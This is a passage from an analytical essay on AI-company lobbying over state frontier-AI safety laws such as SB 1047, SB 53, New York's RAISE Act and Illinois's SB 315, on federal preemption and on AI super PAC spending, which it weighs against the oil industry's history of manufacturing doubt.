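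The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. Fines applied only if the violation had harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and later violations up to 30%. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before it hurt anyone.

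### How the amendments weakened it

The bill had been considerably tougher when the California Legislature amended it in April 2024.

| | April 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million |
| What the protocol had to provide | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
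| Officer's annual statement | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no mention of perjury |
| New state body | A division that would issue safety standards | A nine-member board that would approve another agency's regulations |
| Fines | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Deletion of a model | A court could order it after harm or an imminent threat | Not mentioned |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |

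Wiener had added the $100 million minimum by the start of July so that the bill would not cover start-ups. The Assembly's appropriations committee made many of the other changes in mid-August, when it adopted some of the amendments that Anthropic wanted.

In its letter to the committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalise a company for an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product had uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own protocols and the state to punish those that lied about them. Under its proposal, a company whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share liability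 for it.

This weakened the bill substantially, because the state could no longer fine a developer whose recklessness had not yet caused harm. But the committee did not adopt all of Anthropic's requests. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days (the period that SB 53 later adopted), and the protection for contractors' staff. Legislators also strengthened the bill over the summer by making annual audits compulsory and widening the whistleblower protections.

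On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version his company had proposed. Anthropic believed that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Amodei still worried about ambiguous rules for auditors and about how widely the attorney general might use court orders. Unlike oil companies that advertised doubts about climate change, he warned the governor that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that Congress would probably not act in time. Amodei stopped short of endorsing the bill, and some of the press continued to list Anthropic among its opponents.

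### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill the same day, in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with them. He said that states building their own teams would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back American companies in their competition with China. He also wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

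Kwon did not dispute that AI might help someone make a weapon. He supported the bill's aim of making sure companies develop frontier models safely, and he accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring. To show that the federal government was already acting, he cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and several bills in Congress.

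Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported. This is slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to enforcement by the attorney general and to the new board. But those objections were about who would enforce the rules, and he said nothing against the shutdown capability, the audits or the duty to test. Wiener said the bill would require large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", namely test their models for catastrophic risk.

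Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. Events soon supported him on one point, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order five months after Kwon had relied on it. Wiener also argued in legislative hearings that a company might abandon a promise under new management or pressure for profits, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, which is the kind of change he had in mind. SB 1047 would also have let a company revise its protocol, but would still have banned it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

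Wiener responded to the threat to leave California by saying that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. The final text was less clear, because its definition of a developer did not mention California, and a court might have had to decide how far the law reached. Even so, few developers would have given up Californian customers to avoid it.

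Google and Meta also objected mainly on business grounds. The Markup reports that Google told legislators the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of open models such as Meta's Llama. Neither company said much about the whistleblower protections, even in long letters.

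### Supporters inside and outside the companies

Some of the people who knew the technology best supported the bill. In their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training models of the size the bill covered, wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass it. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported it. Several companies were therefore lobbying against a law that some of their own staff wanted.

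William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, replied to its letter the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised". They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill. They also called the fear of an exodus from California contrived, because OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but stayed.

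Saunders and Kokotajlo's most serious accusation was that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. They argued that the federal measures Kwon had listed did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. The measures were clearly no substitute for SB 1047, they wrote, "and OpenAI knows as much". If that is true, OpenAI misled legislators about the alternatives to the bill. But Saunders and Kokotajlo offered no internal document to support the accusation, which concerns federal policy, not the danger of AI. OpenAI responded that they had mischaracterised its position.

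Kokotajlo also told the news outlet CalMatters, in an article on The Markup's site, that the bill would have prevented the unapproved test of GPT-4 in India in 2022 or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because the bill would have covered only later models. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### The claim that developers could go to prison

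The most heated dispute was about what the bill said. In June 2024 Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, circulated a letter that more than a hundred start-ups signed. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, the letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade association Chamber of Progress, compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang.

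The claim came from a real clause in the version of the bill then before the legislature, which required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, but it means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic, because an honest mistake about what a model might do is not perjury. The April text also protected developers that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith, if they reported the error and stopped using the model until they complied.

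Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, had put the point more carefully, saying that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. In a reply to Wiener on 2 August, its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, conceded that perjury has to be wilful. But he argued that officers would have to swear to judgements about how likely and how severe a catastrophe was, and might fear prosecution if they left out some remote danger (a16z, 2024). He said their lawyers would then tell them to list every imaginable risk, which would make the documents less useful. This concern was reasonable, since companies pad their warnings to investors for the same reason.

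An officer who certified that a model was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon would commit perjury if they had just read an internal report to the contrary, but not if they sincerely believed the claim and turned out to be wrong. The clause would therefore have made it a crime to know privately of a danger and tell the government otherwise, which is almost exactly what the foreknowledge charge alleges. Anthropic asked the committee to remove the word "perjury", and the final bill did not contain it.

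Several other disputed claims were closer to the truth in April than in August. Lovely lists the "kill switch" among a16z's falsehoods, because Wiener had said that the bill never required developers to be able to shut down copies outside their control. But the April text defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies in the possession of "a person", which could include a stranger who had downloaded the model. Ramaswamy argued in August that the wording still did not limit the duty to covered models that the developer controlled. The final text did limit it. Lovely also criticises members of Congress for saying that companies would have to follow official safety guidance. The April bill did require that, though the final version only required companies to consider the guidance.

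Other claims were wrong under every version of the bill. According to Lovely, a16z said that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" have dangerous uses, but the bill never required certainty. Ramaswamy noted that at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and inferred that the law would soon cover many start-ups. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. He was counting models trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10²⁶. He added that computing gets cheaper over time, but that would have helped start-ups, because the bill didn't cover models that cost less than $100 million to train.

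The prison claim is the closest this episode came to manufactured doubt, and it spread in a familiar way. Lovely traces how a16z's arguments reappeared in an article by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist whose company a16z had invested in. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, cited Li when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI's letter then cited Pelosi. But anyone could check the prison claim by reading the bill, whereas an ordinary reader of Exxon's advertisements could not check a climate model. The claim also came from investors, start-ups and a trade group, and OpenAI's letter did not mention prison.

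### Objections that did not depend on a company's interests

Serious people with no AI company to protect also opposed the bill. Lovely, who accuses a16z of lying, says the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball criticized it in good faith. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also opposed it. She had no product to defend, though she was not entirely detached because she represented part of Silicon Valley.

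Lofgren's strongest objection, made in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, was that liability for other people's misuse would lead large companies to stop publishing the open models that smaller firms rely on. The final bill only partly solved this problem. A developer no longer had to be able to shut down copies it did not control, but it did have to take reasonable care that modified copies would not enable a critical harm. Nobody could know how much care was enough until a court ruled, and a cautious company might have stopped publishing before then. In a second letter, on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats acknowledged the amendments but said substantial problems remained.

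The dispute about liability was about whether a model is like other tools. Y Combinator argued that responsibility should rest with the people who misuse a model, as it does with most products. Anthropic agreed that nobody should blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker cannot prevent that use. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to try. This argument is good for models that run on the developer's own computers, but weaker for open models, because users can undo the training that makes them refuse.

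Wiener added that people could already sue any developer whose model harmed them, and that his bill gave only the attorney general a new right to sue. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users limit such claims. But most victims of an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the company whose model the attackers used.

Other critics thought the state should regulate uses of AI instead of models. The same model can write a poem or a computer virus, and laws already forbid making biological weapons and breaking into computers. A use-based law works well for something like hiring, where the employer decides how to use the software and can be punished for discrimination, but one more criminal law will not deter someone planning mass murder. The developer is easier to find than the attacker and can act before anyone dies. The critics were right, though, that the amount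 of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger.

### Whether any company denied the danger

OpenAI and Anthropic treated catastrophic misuse as a real possibility in their letters. Google and Meta complained about the effect on innovation. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature, but accepted that government should regulate AI to reduce its risks. Ramaswamy came closer to dismissing the danger. He wrote that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil", though his reason was that existing law already prohibited the harms.

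a16z had made a worse claim in November 2023, in a letter to President Biden about regulation. It said that researchers had "resolved" the black-box problem, meaning that people could now understand how AI models reach their conclusions. According to Lovely, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus", and Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, later retracted the claim. A false claim about the science in a letter about regulation is much closer to the oil industry's conduct than the claim about prison. But a16z invests in AI companies and does not train frontier models itself, and nothing shows that its partners knew the claim was false when they made it.

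The clearest denial of the danger came from a coalition that included NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. The coalition's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms in the bill "theoretical" and quoted academic research as concluding that models like ChatGPT "pose no existential threat to humanity". Nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Lofgren had also called the risks hypothetical, and even Anthropic used that word for the catastrophes it wanted to prevent. But the quoted research was about whether models can learn new skills on their own. Even if it was right, it did not rule out a person using a model to help make a weapon, the bill's first example of a critical harm.

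Demis Hassabis, Google's head of AI, had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, so an association to which Google belonged was telling the governor something that Hassabis had publicly contradicted. The American Petroleum Institute and the Global Climate Coalition did the same kind of work for oil companies. This is the closest parallel between the two industries in the fight over SB 1047, but it is weak. No public evidence shows that anyone at Google approved the association's wording, and Hassabis's view was already public, so Newsom could learn it without a leaked memo.

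### The veto and what it delayed

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, because it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

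Part of this is persuasive, but a law that covers only some dangerous models may be better than none. The bill was limited to expensive models largely as a concession to people who feared for start-ups. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

Newsom rejected two of the arguments that opponents had sent him: that there was no problem to solve, and that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. If his message reflects his real reasons, neither NetChoice's doubts about the danger nor OpenAI's case for leaving regulation to the federal government persuaded him. He may have had other reasons. He had warned against over-regulation in May, eight members of Congress had urged a veto, as Fortune (2024) reported, and a16z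 had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. Industry opposition very probably made the veto easier, but the record contains nothing like the State Department's note thanking the Global Climate Coalition.

The veto delayed compulsory safety protocols and whistleblower protection in California by only about a year. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, but its audits and most of its fines would not have started until January 2026. SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, took effect that same month.

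The greater loss was the provisions that the later law, SB 53, left out. It does not require annual audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The missing provisions might have mattered after the break-ins of 2026. SB 1047 would have given each developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general, if the models involved were large enough to be covered and the incidents had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The attorney general could then have read the developer's full safety protocol and latest audit, and asked a court to stop any violation they revealed.

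## What companies have lobbied for since SB 1047

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI later supported the stricter Illinois law, while Meta and a group of investors spent heavily to elect politicians who favoured lighter regulation. Much of the industry also wanted federal preemption, a national law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

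### What the three state laws require

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as versions of one template. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
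| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

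The bills in California, New York and Illinois all attracted fights over audits. Legislators added audits to California's SB 53 in the summer of 2025, and the Consumer Technology Association complained to Newsom that they would create "an unworkable compliance regime" (CTA, 2025). Its letter also called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and too broad. The final law left audits out. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement too, but it disappeared during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its audits, but the auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company that promised little would pass easily.

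SB 53 became weaker in other ways. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and instead had to give the state confidential summaries.

So industry pressure probably produced weaker laws, which is the fourth part of the test drawn from the oil case. But the trade groups mainly argued that the rules were vague or unworkable, and a company can say that without misrepresenting what it knows about the danger.

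### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's lobbying for lighter rules began in Europe. In September 2022, it sent EU officials a paper about the draft AI Act. *Time* published the paper in June 2023. The draft reserved its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, and some officials wanted to include general-purpose models in that category. OpenAI responded, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that people could use it in high-risk ways. The final Act took roughly OpenAI's approach and gave general-purpose models separate duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models.

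The paper was reasonable as a statement about GPT-3. It looks bad next to Sam Altman's calls for regulation in 2023, but it doesn't contradict his warnings, which were about far more capable systems.

By August 2025 OpenAI was offering European rules as a substitute for Californian ones. In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state requirements through other governments' frameworks. Under the proposal, as quoted in PYMNTS, California would presume that a company complied if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety"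 and compared it to burdening California's aerospace industry during the Space Race.

The EU code contains real safety duties, so this was not a request to avoid all rules. But agreements with the federal centre are voluntary, and a state that accepted them as compliance would have given up much of its power to check what companies were doing. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* points out that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name, although the legislature was considering the bill at the time.

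OpenAI became more supportive of state regulation in 2026. Both it and Anthropic supported SB 315 in the Illinois legislature, according to Springfield Business Journal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked the state for more regulation in August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI suggested amending SB 53 and backed "compatible" state laws that could become the basis of a national framework, as Willing (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*.

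According to the blog anintent, which was relying on another website, OpenAI had earlier supported a separate Illinois bill that would have let AI companies avoid liability when their models caused catastrophic harm. The blog is a weak source, but if it is right, OpenAI accepted the predictable cost of audits while resisting lawsuits, whose cost it could not predict.

### What Anthropic asked for

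Anthropic has also said it would prefer a federal law, but unlike most of the industry, it wants states to be able to regulate AI until there is one. In June 2025 Dario Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was too blunt, and called for a national transparency standard. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, it wrote that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington", according to AI News.

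Anthropic was more supportive of Illinois's SB 315 than it had been of SB 1047. StateScoop reports that its state policy team praised the Illinois bill for pairing transparency with "independent verification". In 2024 the company had worried about ambiguous rules for auditors and opposed letting the state punish companies for poor precautions before any harm occurred. SB 315 was easier for it to accept because the law tests a company against its own written commitments.

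Anthropic already published such commitments, so its support for these bills is consistent with both sincere concern and the charge that it wants regulation to hold back competitors. Its support is harder to explain as a delaying tactic, because Anthropic backed the bills while they were still before the legislatures and could have failed.

### What Google, Meta and the investors asked for

Google and Meta said less in public. In July 2025, Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, asked Google, Meta and OpenAI for their views on SB 53. Most industry executives then stayed neutral, according to the newsletter of Project Liberty, a group that promotes a more open internet.

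Trade associations that Google and Meta support opposed SB 53 more strongly than the companies themselves did. The Assembly's analysis lists the Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, as an opponent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A company that belongs to such a group can stay neutral under its own name and still help pay for the opposition. So "neutral" poorly describes what Google and Meta wanted, though the record doesn't show how much either company influenced the associations' positions.

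Both companies also wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ten-year ban on state regulation that Amodei opposed. Meta also funded political committees to support candidates, and described the committees as a response to a flood of burdensome state AI bills.

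Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, added a constitutional argument. Two of its executives claimed that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risked regulating commerce between the states, which only Congress may do. This is a serious legal question, since a California law can change a product that people use in Ohio, but states routinely regulate products from elsewhere. The argument is about who may regulate AI, not whether AI is dangerous.

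### Attempts to override the state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again that winter. Ten organisations and several individuals opposed them in a letter to congressional leaders on 2 December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories, who included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that preemption would leave whistleblowers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".

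Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to preempt those laws since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

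In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

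The 2025 ban and the 2026 draft would both have overridden state laws, but only the draft included federal safety rules in return. It would have required audits twice as often as Illinois does, and a company that supported it would have accepted more outside scrutiny than any state imposes.

### How much the companies and their allies spent on elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April, the network said it had raised more than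 $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in that network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The network's super PACs raised their money separately, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Amodei as a $1 million donor. Anthropic's gift could still help campaigns indirectly, because money for public education can free other donors to pay for them.

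*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on federal races, while another tracker puts the total at $79 million. In Gage's count, groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million and groups that favour lighter ones spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by committees with money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so it doesn't measure what AI companies spent.

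| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
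| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, so his defeat was Leading the Future's clearest success. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The Democrats Public First backed did well in November, including Scott Wiener, who is going to Congress, but most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in that election, so it is hard to tell from the results what either network's money achieved.

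The spending was more successful in California, where the races drew little attention. Meta put $65 million into two committees for state races, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones. At least nine candidates supported by technology companies or other businesses won, according to Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (2026).

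In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking the labour leader Ada Briceño and promoting her rival, Mark Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Briceño says it decided the race, and it may have. But Airbnb and Larsen have their own reasons to want a friendlier legislature, and KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that the technology groups mostly won by backing Democrats in safe districts.

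Technology interests supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races, an unusually large share. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026), companies said they were speaking up for themselves like any other interest group, and they did use the same methods.

### What the advertisements said

Oil companies bought newspaper space to argue about climate science, whereas the AI networks' advertisements mostly left AI out. Before the March primary in Texas, a committee in the Leading the Future network spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China". Leading the Future's attacks on Bores focused on his former job at Palantir, a data company that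 works for the immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's backers.

Public First's committees did much the same. News Times (2026) found the text on both sides so generic that AI might have written it.

None of the advertisements in this sample told voters that AI was safe, though others may have. A voter who saw a message about immigration or Donald Trump had no way of knowing that AI investors had paid for it in the hope of changing AI law. That is deceptive, and a good reason to require clearer labels on political advertising, but it is different from disputing the evidence about a danger.

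Leading the Future may have had a more ambitious aim. *The Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, said that the group wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity. If so, it hoped to end the debate by defeating politicians who raised the issue. But this is the newspaper's description, and a leaked strategy document in the group's own words would be much stronger evidence.

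### The carbon tax comparison

In 2021 an investigator from Greenpeace UK posed as a recruiter and recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist. The company had supported a carbon tax for years, but McCoy said the tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a "talking point". ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said McCoy's comments did not represent the company's position.

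Critics suspect that AI companies, too, ask for a federal law they expect Congress never to pass, and use the request to argue against state laws that would otherwise take effect. The whistleblower groups' letter makes this accusation, saying that the industry actors demanding preemption "have consistently opposed federal legislation". It gives no examples, and nobody has produced a recording like McCoy's from an AI company.

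Even without a recording, researchers can check how a company responds to state laws while Congress waits. Anthropic doesn't fit the comparison, because it supported SB 53, saying that Washington was too slow. OpenAI fit it better in 2024 and 2025 than in 2026, when it supported the Illinois law. Google and Meta fit best, because they lobbied for a ten-year ban that would have removed state rules without putting any federal ones in their place. That lobbying doesn't show that either company privately wanted Congress to do nothing, which is what ExxonMobil's lobbyist more or less admitted about the carbon tax.

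### The honest case for one national standard

A company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere. If Illinois and New York require different tests before release, the developer has to satisfy both, and the second test may not make anyone safer. Harms also cross state lines. A cyberattack that uses a model developed in California may shut down a hospital in Georgia, whose voters had no say in California's law.

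OpenAI's argument over SB 1047 that the federal government has the expertise has some merit too, because federal agencies hold classified information about biological weapons and foreign hackers that state attorneys general can't easily get. A single incident register would also make patterns easier to spot. Like the companies, California and Illinois wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules, and both stopped their own cities and counties from regulating frontier AI separately.

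OpenAI wrote in 2025 that state legislatures were considering a thousand AI bills. That number is evidence of a burden, but most of those bills had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the safety laws that have passed are much alike. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the three states have already created "essentially a national framework". A company that meets the strictest rule on each point can comply with all three laws.

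There is therefore a good case for a national standard, but not for removing state laws before one exists. Anyone who wants uniformity for its own sake should be willing to leave the state laws in place until federal ones take effect. They should also accept a federal standard at least as strict as the one in Illinois, because a weaker one would reduce the level of safety required of companies as well as the number of rules they have to follow.

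### The evidence that businesses give to regulators

Companies also lobby by writing to federal agencies, which must ask for public comments before they make most rules. Oil and tobacco companies used research to shape such decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether AI companies do the same.

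The researchers used a language model to extract every citation, checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared groups after adjusting for comment length. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

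Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own research. When they did, 64% of the work they cited had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The comparison includes only 117 citations by businesses, and the researchers treat the difference as a lead for further study.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with technical information. They add that citing so little is hard to reconcile with the industry's demands for evidence-based policy, and that those demands may be a way to delay regulation. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Their business group covers 709 comments from firms of every kind, and OpenAI or Google may behave differently from a small software company. The study also counts citations without assessing their accuracy or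 what the commenters wanted the agency to do.

The written comments don't show the industry promoting its own rival science, as the tobacco companies did. But lobbyists can spread manufactured doubt without citing research, in meetings that leave no record.

### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations for the companies' behaviour have come up so far. Three are the foreknowledge charge (listed below as concealed fear), the hype charge and the moat charge. The other two are that the companies are sincerely concerned, and that, like most businesses, they dislike anything that could get them fined or sued. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were true.

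| Explanation | Opposes a strict bill | Denies the danger to legislators | Accepts outside audits | Wants small rivals exempt | Accepts liability for catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed fear | Yes | Yes | No | Either | No |
| Hype | Usually | No | Either | Either | No |
| Moat | Only if it spares rivals | No | Yes, if rivals must too | No | Either |
| Sincere concern | Sometimes | No | Yes | Either | Yes |
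| Dislike of liability | Yes | Either | If they are cheap | Either | No |

The scores below are judgements about how well each company's record since 2024 matches those predictions.

| Company | Concealed fear | Hype | Moat | Sincere concern | Dislike of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Poor | Partial | Poor | Partial | Good |
| Anthropic | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good | Partial |
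| Google | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial | Good |
| Meta | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

OpenAI warns of catastrophe and has accepted audits, but it opposed SB 1047 and reportedly sought protection from lawsuits. Anthropic scores "partial" on dislike of liability because it opposed penalties that would apply before any harm had occurred, but proposed that careless companies share liability once it had. Google gets a mixed score for sincerity because its head of AI has asked for a slowdown while the company funds candidates who want lighter rules.

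Meta and Andreessen Horowitz score "partial" on concealed fear because they resist regulation and play down extreme risks, as a company hiding its fears would. But there is no sign that either has such fears. A sixth possibility is that they believe the danger is small, which would lead them to behave in nearly the same way.

### Why opposing one bill proves so little

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over the alternatives. It divides the chance of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false:

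LR = P(evidence | concealed fear) / P(evidence | other explanations)

Suppose, for illustration, that the five explanations start out equally likely, at 20% each. Assume a company would have a 90% chance of opposing a bill like SB 1047 if it were concealing its fears or merely disliked liability, a 70% chance under the hype explanation, and a 40% chance under either the moat explanation or sincere concern. The average for the four alternatives to concealment is then 60%, so opposition is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely under concealment as under the alternatives.

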